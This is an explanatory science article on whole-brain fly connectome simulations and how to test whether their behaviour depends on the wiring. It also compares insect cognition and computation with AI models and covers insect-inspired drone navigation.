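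Wang and colleagues describe their version as orders of magnitude faster than ordinary hardware, with a larger advantage when fewer neurons are active. If the ranges in the table cover the same runs, the gain was about 80-fold at the lowest activity but only 2.4-fold at the highest. Shiu and colleagues' original program took about five minutes per simulated second on one processor thread, so a faster version lets researchers run more experiments. Speed also matters for controlling a robot, which requires the model to run in real time, but it does not make the model more faithful to the fly.

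Ye's tests show how little a convenient check can reveal about a simulation's fidelity. The FPGA's output matched a software version of the same model, which confirms only that the chip does the intended arithmetic. Ye also fed images of handwritten digits to the model's visual neurons and trained a simple classifier to identify the digits from the activity of 554 other neurons. The classifier was right 87% of the time. To fit the model on the chip, Ye had to store each neuron's state in fewer bits. Only 42% of the spikes then matched those of the uncompressed model exactly, yet none of the 10,000 digit predictions changed. A cruder format that Ye tried in software suppressed 63% of the spikes, and accuracy rose slightly to 88%. The digit test therefore can't show that the model behaves like a fly's brain, because the model can pass it after losing most of its spikes.

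### Why neuron count is a poor milestone

Neuron count is a poor measure of a brain simulation, because anyone can raise it by simplifying the neurons or inventing the wiring, and both make the model less like a brain. The 2018 cortex model in the table ran up to 2.6 billion neurons in real time on one chip, about 37 times as many as a mouse has by Zanichelli and colleagues' count. R. M. Wang, Thakur and van Schaik could fit so many because the chip generated the connections from a repeating pattern instead of storing a separate list for every neuron. A real connectome can't be generated this way, so Ye had to store a table of all 25.6 million of the fly's connections in memory outside the chip.

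A high neuron count is also unnecessary for many behaviours. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) studied a circuit of 148 neurons that another team had cut down from a larger model of walking in the fly. The circuit still produced the walking rhythm in all 32 test runs, but failed when any one of three key neurons was removed. It also reportedly no longer changes its rhythm properly when the stimulus changes. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that their results describe a simulator and not what a living fly needs. Even so, walking movements from a model with 160,000 neurons would be weak evidence that most of those neurons are doing anything useful.

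A better milestone would specify, before anyone runs the experiments, which animal's map the model follows, what share of the neurons it includes and which results it has to predict. For a fly, the model could have to identify at least 12 of the 14 cell types that trigger feeding in a test like Shiu and colleagues', with no more than one false positive. It would then have to do equally well on a behaviour that nobody used to tune it. A team could reach that target with the neurons already in the map, but would probably have to measure some of the peptides and background activity that current models leave out.

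## Testing whether a simulated fly depends on its wiring

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, co-founder of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that follows a trail of taste towards some banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. According to ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026), he wrote that this closed the loop "from perception to action for the first time in a whole-brain emulation". A couple of days later the chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

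The brain in the video was mainly Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model, which falls just short of a minimal emulation. Eon's main addition was a body, which makes a brain model much more convincing to watch but also makes it harder to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the brain.

### How Eon's fly works

Eon used NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics program calculates how the body moves as its legs push against the ground. Wang-Chen and Ramdya, who helped build NeuroMechFly, note in *The embodied brain* (2026) that some properties of such bodies are hard to measure, including how strongly each joint responds to a command. Modellers often have to choose those values themselves.

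The company explained its method a few days after the video, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon picked by hand. Two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, set the turning, and another, oDN1, sets the forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.
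4. Ready-made controllers convert those signals into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

A walking fly takes about 11 steps a second, so the body gets about six updates per step. Eon says this update rate may be too slow for some behaviours.

The brain model therefore affects when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but not how it moves its legs. In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord controls leg movement. Even headless flies can walk, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. Eon's model has no nerve cord, and its walking comes from slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, which engineers trained to imitate real flies.

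Eon compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to predict a car's path, but an engine runs equally well under any driver. Similarly, smooth movement by the simulated fly isn't evidence that its wiring is in control.

### Objections and replies

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already walk can turn noisy or badly timed signals into normal-looking steps. The foundation, which works on brain emulation, adds that the virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. If so, a three-line script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise keep walking could have produced much the same video.

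The foundation also points out that the simulation used two separate brain models. Shiu and colleagues' model selected the fly's actions, but the flickering neurons shown beside the fly came from Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system. Eon calls this visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, made a similar objection in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model did better. The article says Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes hand-set connections and controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's objection applies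 either way, because something other than the connectome produces the walking.

Eon is much more cautious in its written account than in its posts. The company says it chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and left out learning, hormones and states such as hunger. It also says the work doesn't prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

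Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the first author of the brain model, told The Transmitter that the fly was not "a full blown copy". He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" is the better name, because Wang-Chen and Ramdya define a digital twin as a model of one particular animal that researchers keep updating with measurements, and Eon's fly combines the brain of one animal with the body of another. Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. If so, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload, and calling the new fly an upload doesn't identify what the new work added.

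### A worm's network in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues released a "digital sphinx" with a worm's brain and a fly's body. The brain was a network based on the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, and they kept its connections fixed. They linked it to the body through two artificial neural networks that could learn. One converted the fly body's sensations into input for the worm's neurons, and the other converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's joints. They trained these two networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They rewarded matching the movements of real flies, and the sphinx learned to walk like a fly.

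A worm has no legs, so its connectome can't contain instructions for walking on six legs, and the trained networks must have supplied most of that skill. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that activity in even 300 neurons is varied enough for a learning program to map onto leg movements. Lifelike walking is therefore very weak evidence that the brain model is right when the link between brain and body is learned.

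The worm's wiring may still have contributed something. Tuthill and his co-authors wrote that a randomly connected network would do just as well, but reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out that they hadn't tried one. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and the trained networks may have used that rhythm. One reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. One way would be to scramble the worm's connections, train the interface again and see whether the walking gets worse.

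Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They used a fly's connectome as the fixed connections of a controller for flybody, a simulated fly that can walk and fly. They trained almost everything else, including how sensations enter the network, how each neuron responds and how the output neurons move the body. They then trained three other networks the same way. The table gives the fly's average heading error in degrees.

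| Controller | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning fast at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.8 | 13.9 |
| Random connections | 12.1 | 125.4 |

The real wiring gave the smallest error at every speed and turning rate tested, and it learned fastest. The comparison was slightly uneven because only the real connectome had connections of different strengths, but a version of it with equal strengths still beat the alternatives. The fly's wiring therefore seems a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body.

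But the rewired network also learned to walk, so walking alone is not evidence of realistic wiring. Training can also compensate for mistakes in the modeled biology. Jin and colleagues' trained controller walked even though it treated glutamate as excitatory, which experiments in flies have found to be inhibitory. The same change made the predictions of Shiu and colleagues' untrained model much worse.

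### Removing the trained parts

To find out what the wiring does by itself, researchers can set every connection's strength from its synapse count, link the network to the body by a simple fixed rule, and write down what will count as success before running any simulations. They can then give rewired controls the same test.

A common way to rewire a network is to take two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swap their targets, so that A connects to D and C to B. After enough swaps, each neuron still has the same number of inputs and outputs, but its partners are random. If the rewired network still produces the behaviour, the behaviour doesn't depend on which neurons connect to which.

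The result depends on how much of the original structure the exchanges preserve. Scrambling a whole nervous system may cut the eyes off from the legs, and then almost any behaviour will seem to need the real wiring. Exchanging connections only among neurons of the same type is a stricter test, because it keeps the broad routes and changes only which individual neurons connect. Comparing several kinds of control shows which features of the wiring matter.

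Using too few rewired networks as controls can also mislead by chance. With five controls, a real network that is no different from them will still score highest or lowest of the six one time in three. It takes 39 controls to reduce that to one time in twenty.

### Rhythm and coordination in the nerve cord

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, used this approach to study walking. They simulated about 10,000 neurons that control the legs in each of two male flies, including the male that Berg and colleagues mapped, but did not simulate a body. They applied a constant drive to two descending neurons that make flies walk forwards, and recorded the activity of the motor neurons that would move the legs.

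The team adjusted only three numbers: the overall strength of the connections, the relative strength of inhibition, and the drive. They tried the same 132 combinations on every network, real or rewired, and kept the best for each. Tuning only the real networks would have given them an unfair advantage.

They measured rhythm and coordination separately. To swing a leg back and forth, a fly has to contract the opposing muscles at a joint in turn. For each of 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups, the team calculated the correlation r between the activity of the two groups' motor neurons:

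coordination = average of −r over the 20 pairs, with a pair counting as 0 unless both groups are active

Perfect alternation in every pair gives 1, and opposing muscles that always contract together give −1.

With each network at its most rhythmic setting, 19 of 40 rewired controls were more rhythmic than the real network in the first fly, and 8 of 30 were in the second. Oscillation alone therefore does not distinguish a model nerve cord with real wiring from a scrambled one.

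On coordination, however, the real network scored higher than every control, with 0.31 against at most 0.15 in the first fly and 0.17 against at most 0.08 in the second. The likely reason is that neurons that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent, an arrangement the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago. Guan and colleagues found this pattern in both real networks and in none of the rewired ones.

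The team tested this explanation by swapping inputs between the motor neurons of opposing muscles, while keeping the total excitation and inhibition of most motor neurons almost unchanged. Coordination fell below zero in both flies, meaning the opposing muscles tended to contract together. When the team swapped inputs among motor neurons for the same muscle group, the networks kept 89% of their coordination in the first fly and 78% in the second. This test is better evidence than the comparison with fully rewired networks, because the swap changes one feature of the wiring and leaves most of the rest alone.

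The results were weaker in the second fly. By the criteria written beforehand, the coordination result was "strong" in the first fly and "moderate" in the second. The experiment with exchanged inputs formally missed its targets in the second fly, partly because too few motor neurons stayed active. The criteria were only partly blind, because the team had already seen results from the first fly's real network and a few of its controls when it wrote them.

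Guan and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict if activating each of 12 groups of neurons makes a fly extend or bend its legs. The model was right about 7 groups, which is no better than guessing, while a rule based only on each group's neurotransmitter was right about 9.

A score of 0.31 is also far below 1. In the first fly, only 9 of the 20 pairs contributed to it, and 6 of those were at the joints where the legs meet the body. The team still has to compare the predicted timing with recordings from walking flies. The study shows that some leg coordination in the model depends on the real wiring, but not that the model could walk.

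### A simulated fly that finds odours

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a whole nervous system to a body. They built the model from BANC, the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using 172,433 simple spiking neurons. That is more than the roughly 160,000 neurons usually given for this map, partly because they included some 6,400 cells labelled as non-neuronal, which had almost no effect. They used the neuron equations and settings from Shiu and colleagues unchanged.

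Before adding the body, they tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known. To pass, a pathway had to carry a signal to its target, stop carrying it when they rewired the network, and meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. Seven passed: two for taste, two for escape, two for steering and one for grooming.

Some of the failures show what the map leaves out. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, could not activate the motor neuron for the jumping muscle, because in a fly that link is largely electrical. The pathway worked once the team added a connection by hand. A steering neuron failed because it acts partly by reducing activity in the legs' motor neurons, which were already silent in the model. In general, pathways worked if they supplied at least 2% of their target's input synapses and failed if they supplied 0.03% or less.

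The two steering passes are less impressive than they sound, because the criterion required only that activating the neurons on one side increase the drive to the legs on that side. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

The model's sense of smell was even less realistic. Insects learn to associate smells with reward or harm in a brain region called the mushroom body. An odour normally activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. In the model it activated 68%, and the cells that responded most strongly were nearly the same for two different odours. Once started, the activity continued without any odour. The team traced this to one class of excitatory neuron, which in living flies acts largely through electrical synapses. When they reduced the strength of those neurons' chemical synapses to 15%, about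 6% of the Kenyon cells responded.

Minnick and colleagues then put the original network, without this correction, into NeuroMechFly. They ran 20 simulated flies, which differed only in their random input and starting conditions, through nine walled arenas containing 32 odour sources. The flies reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for flies with rewired networks. The best rewired fly found 11 sources, while the worst normal one found 27. The team also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them in flies with their senses disconnected, facing 30 degrees off the original direction. These flies reached 2%.

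The team tested learning by weakening synapses from active Kenyon cells whenever an artificial punishment signal was on. After training, none of the 20 flies reached an odour they had all reached before. But they also failed to reach it when the team had given the signal without the odour, so they had not learned to connect the two. With the corrected synapses, flies trained with the odour and signal together avoided the odour, while those given only the signal still went to it. The model could therefore learn an association only after the correction. The team chose the 15% to match the activity of real Kenyon cells, not to make the learning work.

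### Where the navigation came from

Finding 95% of the sources against 18% for rewired networks looks like strong evidence that the connectome can navigate. It is much weaker than it looks, because of how the network controlled the body. NeuroMechFly's built-in controller produced the stepping, and the leg motor neurons only adjusted the size of each leg's steps. A hand-written rule did the steering. It read the odour on each side of the head directly from the arena and shortened the steps on the stronger side, which turned the fly that way:

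step size on that side = normal size × (1 − 0.8 × e × v), but never below 30% of normal

Here e runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much the odour differs between the two sides. A difference of 1% is enough to bring e to almost exactly 1. The network supplies v, which is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, with the whole difference divided by a constant.

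With the real wiring, v averaged 1.41. When e is 1, that shortens the steps to the 30% minimum and the fly turns sharply. With rewired networks, v averaged only 0.11, which shortens the steps to 91%, so the fly barely turns. The network only has to produce a v above about 0.88 for the sharpest possible turn.

Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn. When they set v to 1.44 by hand in an arena with three sources, flies without a working mushroom body found all three, and rewired flies found 2.55 on average.

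In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and tested the rule more thoroughly. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Condition | Original study | Rebuilt version | Rebuilt version, v fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Rewired | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Real wiring, odour rule off | not tested | 1.9 | not applicable |
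| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | not applicable |

With the rule off, the real wiring did no better than a random walk, even though the network still produced its usual v. With v fixed, the real, rewired and damaged networks performed similarly, so the wiring mattered in the original experiment only because it determined the size of v.

The rebuilt version differs from the original. Its flies found 71% of the sources instead of 95%, a gap larger than the 15 percentage points Muñoz Arias had set in advance as the margin, and he had to guess details such as the layout of the arenas. But the original team's experiment with v set by hand supports the same conclusion. The replay experiment isn't evidence against that conclusion, because replaying old commands also stops the rule from receiving information about the odour.

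Muñoz Arias also tried steering through descending neurons, without the hand-written odour rule. The female network reached only 5.0 sources, and replaying its commands without sensory input did about as well, so smell wasn't guiding it. At 15 millimetres from a source, the odour differs by less than 1% between the antennae. The hand-written rule can make the fly turn sharply in response to a difference that small, but the network didn't respond to it.

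### What the wiring did produce

Muñoz Arias simulated the complete nervous systems of a female and a male fly and found several responses that needed no engineered help. Sugar on the mouthparts made both simulated flies extend the proboscis. The response survived when he exchanged connections within cell types, but broader rewiring silenced the motor neuron MN9, and shuffling the synapse counts nearly silenced it. Feeding in the model therefore depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, not on the exact partners within a type.

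The legs also resisted being pushed. When something bent a joint, sensory neurons in the leg activated motor neurons that opposed the movement, although in the female this worked in only one direction. Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated muscles with several kinds of motor and artificial muscle, and the reflex still occurred in 39 of 40 tests, so it is unlikely to be a side effect of one particular body model.

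Neither fly could stand up or walk on six legs. In flight, the simulated fly tipped over within a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for walking and stable flight, which the connectome could then direct. Single legs produced a rhythm only when he replaced the spiking neurons with a model of average firing rates.

The two maps also gave different results. An expanding dark disc, which a fly would take for an approaching predator, triggered a take-off signal in the male network but never in the female one. Some of the differences come from gaps in the data, such as the poorly labelled left eye in the female map.

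### Questions for the next claim

Eon's next goal is a mouse brain. Anyone who announces a working copy of an animal should be able to answer these questions:

- Does the behaviour survive if you disconnect the brain model, or hold each of its output signals constant? If so, the body's controllers or a hand-written rule are producing it.
- Did you train anything between the brain and the body? If so, how well does the same training work with a rewired brain?
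- How many rewired controls did you run, what did each kind preserve, and did you tune them as carefully as the real network?
- When did you write down the criteria for success, and which tests did the model fail?
- Does the result hold with a second animal's map?
- Does the activity inside the model match recordings from living animals that you didn't use to build it?
- Can other people run your code?

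## Comparing machines with insects

If a machine only has to match what an insect does, its builders can ignore the connectome and use any method that works. "Insect-level" may then mean matching the insect on one specified task, such as telling flowers apart, or on all the tasks it can do. Machines have matched insects on some single tasks. Matching them on all tasks is much harder, because an insect does everything with the same small brain.

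### Bees and an image classifier

As an intern at Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, Eleni Shor compared image classifiers with bees on one task. Shor wanted to test Ajeya Cotra's argument that the classifiers were about as good as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computing. If Cotra was right, brains would be a reasonable yardstick for AI.

For the bees, she relied on an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A honeybee flew into a maze of three chambers and passed through a hole in a sample picture. From the second chamber it could see four more pictures on the far wall of the third, each with a tube in the middle. They showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Sugar water lay behind the picture that matched the sample. Zhang's team changed the sample and shuffled the four pictures every ten minutes, so a bee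 couldn't succeed by remembering where the sugar had been.

After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the matching picture 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They did just as well with two new sets of pictures. In a harder test, the sample and the correct answer were different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two landscapes. The bees had only practised exact matches, but they still chose the right category about 60% of the time.

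The bees chose at random when all the pictures were identical, so they weren't smelling the sugar. Bees in a separate maze learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, so those pictures didn't look the same to them. But the sugar stayed in place during the tests, so the bees may have learned a little as they went.

Shor compared this with few-shot classification, in which a program sees only a few labelled examples of each category before sorting new images. She estimated that a bee in the maze saw each picture at about 20 by 20 pixels, and chose a standard set of photographs measuring 32 by 32. Programs tested on that set usually pick from five categories rather than four, so she calculated that the bees' 60% would be about 55% with five choices. The programs scored from about 70% to 90%, so she took the weakest, a 2019 network by Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues that scored 72.8%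 with one example per category.

To estimate the bee's computing she borrowed Carlsmith's assumptions about human neurons and applied them to a million neurons and a billion synapses:

10^9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP ≈ 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s

10^6 neurons × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^10 FLOP/s

She assigned a third of the total to the task, because the mushroom bodies occupy about a third of the brain, and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose. That comes to 2 × 10^10 operations per choice. For Lee's network she got 2 × 10^7 operations per image, a thousandth as many.

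### What the factor of 1,000 depends on

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was biased in the machine's favour. Lee's network only sorts images, while a bee's visual system must also detect movement and judge distance. A bee could probably also classify very different images, such as stylised drawings, that the network could not. A bee may even recognise the right picture but land on the wrong one because it wants to do something else, so it might classify with 90% accuracy but choose correctly only 60% of the time.

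Shor agreed about stylised images, since bees can sort abstract shapes by symmetry with about 85% accuracy. The maze results also fit Shah's last point. The bees did no better at finding an identical picture than at finding one from the same category, so most of their mistakes probably came from poor eyesight or lack of interest rather than trouble with categories.

Shah wanted to know how much computing power an AI with very large effects on the world would need. Shor's result, taken at face value, suggested 1,000 times less than a human brain. Shah divided that factor by 50, giving about 20 times less, and called the number a wild guess.

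The arithmetic is another reason to discount the estimated gap. Shor estimated the computation Lee's network needs by taking a count for ResNet-18, a better-known network, and scaling it down according to depth and image size. But ResNet-18 shrinks its image to a quarter of the width and height before most of its computation, and Lee's network doesn't. Lee's has four blocks of three main layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters, and halves the image's width and height after each block. Counting the multiplications layer by layer gives about 5 × 10^8 per image, some 25 times Shor's figure, which reduces the gap from 1,000 to about 40. A bee also has to look at five pictures, the sample and the four choices. If the network has to process five as well, the gap is only about eightfold.

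The uncertainty about the bee's computation is larger than any of these corrections. The bee uses about 3 × 10^8 operations per choice if we take the lowest of Carlsmith's values throughout, and about 2 × 10^12 if we take the highest. The low figure is roughly an eighth of what the network needs for five pictures, and the high figure is about 700 times that amount. So we can't say which of the two is more efficient. The result is compatible with Cotra's view that brains and AI systems need broadly similar amounts of computing, but with a range this wide, the comparison was unlikely to contradict it.

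### The same test with newer models

Today, a general model that accepts both images and text would be a better match for the bee. It can take the sample and the four choices in a single request, with no training on the maze. Shor thought a bee's learning was more like a language model picking up a task from examples in its input than like training. General models of 2025 and 2026 also recognise drawings, diagrams and photographs, which largely removes Shah's objection about narrowness. They would almost certainly score above 60% on Zhang's pictures at full resolution, though a fair test would blur the pictures to what a bee can see.

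They would also use far more computing than Lee's network. Marshall and Barron (2024) report in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* that versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 have 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Such a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text or of an image. If five pictures take 1,000 tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10^13 operations, or 800 times Shor's estimate for the bee. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 40,000 times Shor's estimate.

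A program built only for the task being compared may need less computing than a bee, while a program with broad abilities needs much more but can also do a great deal that no bee can. Neither comparison shows how much computing it would take to do what a bee does and nothing else.

### Counting AI models in bees

People who compare AI with brains sometimes use the bee as a unit, treating each parameter as one synapse. If a bee has a billion synapses, GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, is equivalent to 175 bees. A human brain, with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, is equivalent to 100,000 to a million bees.

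Comparisons that use the honeybee as a unit are uncertain, because nobody has counted a honeybee's synapses. Marshall and Barron infer from the fruit fly connectome that a bee has fewer than half a billion, so GPT-3 would have at least 350 times as many parameters as a bee has synapses.

A more serious problem is that a parameter and a synapse may contribute very different amounts to ability, so counting in bees conveys a network's size vividly but is a poor measure of what it can do. A small network trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly, so parameter counts are hard to interpret without the amount of training. This weakens the conclusion some people draw that a parameter is worth ten or a hundred synapses because GPT-3 writes fluent prose with a tiny fraction of a human's synapse count. That comparison also ignores everything else that human synapses do.

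### What an insect does with a small brain

A honeybee's brain has under a million neurons and a volume of about one cubic millimetre. If it uses as much power per unit of volume as a human brain, it runs on about 15 microwatts. The Raspberry Pi, a small computer common on research drones, draws several watts, or a few hundred thousand times as much.

A bee can fly without practice. Marshall and Barron report that it can navigate well after about twenty minutes of structured flight around the hive. It can then forage several kilometres away, choose among flowers that open and fade during the day, tell its nestmates where food is, and help to build the comb and raise the young. It learns a simple route to a new food source in three or four visits. Ants that lose a leg change their gait and keep walking, and bees with torn wings still forage.

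Researchers have also found insect abilities that are less obviously useful. According to Discover's *Honeybees see the difference between numbers*, bees in a Y-shaped maze matched patterns by the number of items, up to four, even when the items differed in colour and shape. Other researchers have trained bees to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. Bees can also transfer the idea of "same" or "different" from one sense to another, for example from colours to smells.

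Bumblebees also learn from each other. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (2023), Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues gave colonies boxes that a bee could open in two ways. A few bees in colonies without a trained demonstrator worked out how to open the boxes, but they were much less proficient than bees in colonies with one. Ars Technica's *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which pairs of bees learned to push a Lego block, or a door at the end of a tunnel, to get a reward.

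In nearly all of this work, the animals were trained or watched a demonstrator. *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*, from Queen Mary University of London, describes an earlier experiment in which bumblebees rolled a ball to a set place for food, but only after they had learned where the ball belonged. Such results show that insects learn quickly, but provide less evidence about how they handle unfamiliar problems.

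### Bumblebees and the ball

Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues addressed that question in *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees* (*Science*, 4 June 2026) by adapting Wolfgang Köhler's century-old experiment, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a hanging banana.

*Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes a round arena about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 high, too low for a bee to fly in. The bees first learned that a blue artificial flower on the floor held sugar, and got used to a small foam ball. Then the team put the ball on top of the flower, and the bees pushed it off to feed. In the test, the flower was on the ceiling, out of reach, above one of four pits that fitted the ball. About 75% of the bees rolled the ball into the right pit, climbed onto it and reached the flower. Each bee had one trial of up to 15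 minutes, according to the team's dataset, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026). Bees unfamiliar with the ball failed, whether or not they knew the flower.

Loukola told NPR in *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026) that this result alone could come from play, because bumblebees love rolling balls. A bee that rolled one for long enough might push it under the flower by luck. The team therefore ran two more kinds of test, and Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* gives the counts. When a barrier hid the flower from the ball's starting point, 16 of 22 bees still pushed the ball through an opening to the flower's side. In the last experiment, the bees saw a flower in one of two compartments, which the team then hid from view. Of 30 bees, 23 rolled the ball into the correct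 compartment, 16 of them without trying the other side first. Random choices would produce 23 or more correct bees in only about one in 400 experiments.

The last experiment is good evidence that a bee can remember a hidden place and move an object there. It is weaker evidence that the bee understands why the ball helps, because the trial ended once the ball was in a compartment. A bee could have scored just as well by heading for the remembered flower and pushing the ball along.

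The bees' preparation leaves a similar gap. In University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees had never been trained to roll the ball. They had never practised rolling it under a flower, but they had earned sugar by pushing it off one. The groups that failed had neither this experience nor familiarity with the ball, so comparing the groups can't show which of the two mattered. Testing bees that knew the ball but had never moved it for a reward would show whether familiarity alone was enough.

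Loukola says his team isn't claiming that bees think like humans. Even interpreted cautiously, the result is impressive, because the bees combined two things they had learned separately and solved an unfamiliar problem on their first trial. Few robots could do that without a programmer who knew the answer.

### Robots built on insect principles

Engineers have copied several insect methods because they take so little computing. Landing is a good example. As a bee approaches a surface, the view expands at a rate equal to its speed divided by its distance. A bee or a drone can land smoothly by holding this rate constant. If c is the chosen rate and h is the height, the speed of descent is always c × h, and the height shrinks as

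h = h₀ e^(−ct)

where h₀ is the starting height. With c at 0.5 per second, a drone descends at 2 metres per second from a height of 4 metres, and at 20 centimetres per second when it is 40 centimetres up. It never has to know its height or its speed, only their ratio, which a camera can measure. The method becomes unstable close to the ground, because any delay in the controls makes the drone bob up and down unless it reacts more gently as it descends.

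Insects combine two methods to find their way home. In path integration, they add up the directions and distances they have travelled to estimate where home is. Small errors accumulate, so near home they also rely on remembered views. AntBot, a 2.3-kilogram six-legged robot from 2019, uses path integration outdoors much as desert ants do. Many other robots retrace their outward route using stored views. In 2024 Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft University of Technology flew a 56-gram drone back along routes of up to 100 metres using about 0.65 kilobytes of memory. Retracing works well among obstacles, but after a winding trip over open ground it takes longer than going straight home, as bees and ants do.

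*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, May 2026) combines the two methods in a drone system called Bee-Nav. The Delft team included two of van Dijk's co-authors. The drone first makes a short flight in loops around home, taking pictures in all directions and using path integration to label each one with the direction and distance to home. A small neural network learns to predict that label from the picture. The drone can then fly far away, return in a straight line by path integration, and use the network to correct the accumulated error once it reaches the learned area.

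In simulations with path integration as poor as the real drone's, the learned area had to cover only about 4% of the total flight area for 99% of returning flights to reach it. With a compass, which the real drone didn't use, 0.24% was enough. Near home, the drone takes a picture, turns, moves and repeats. If the network estimates that home is 5 metres away, the drone flies about 0.75 metres before taking another picture, and its steps get shorter as it approaches.

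| Setting | Length of flight | Returned to within 0.5 metres of home |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor arena, visual homing only | a few metres | 48 of 48 |
| Larger halls and a small outdoor court | 30 to 110 metres | 100% |
| Large field, light wind | 200 to 330 metres | 80% |
| Large field, strong wind | 200 to 330 metres | 50% |

About 70% of the long flights, which ranged up to 600 metres, succeeded. These percentages are rough because Ou and colleagues made only four or five full flights in each environment. Even if the true success rate were only 47%, four flights in a row would all succeed about one time in twenty.

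The networks take up 3.4 and 42.3 kilobytes. Ou and colleagues compare these sizes with hundreds of megabytes for detailed maps, and with 500 kilobytes for an earlier tiny drone that navigated an area of 4 by 5 metres. But the Bee-Nav figures cover only the networks' parameters. Each input picture has about a million values, so it needs at least 20 times as much memory as the larger network. The drone also carried a Raspberry Pi 4, and in most experiments a laptop on the ground trained the network. Training on the drone also worked, but was less accurate.

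Other conditions made the task easier than a bee's. The team placed objects in the large field as landmarks, and a separate depth camera handled obstacles in some experiments. The drone learned only one home, and it could not recognise when it had arrived or search if it got lost. A referee in the published *Peer Review File* called the algorithm "interesting but not strikingly original". Earlier robots had used both of its components. The advance was combining them on a real drone that got home from hundreds of metres away.

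Bee-Nav's larger network has 10,820 parameters, about one hundred-thousandth of the number of synapses in a bee's brain, if a parameter counts as a synapse. The rest of the bee's brain does everything that Bee-Nav leaves to other hardware or doesn't attempt, so the difference in size doesn't show that the bee wastes most of its brain.

### Built-in structure or large-scale training

Marshall and Barron think robots should copy more from insects and rely less on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Marshall is affiliated with Opteran Technologies, which develops robot navigation based on insect brains, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

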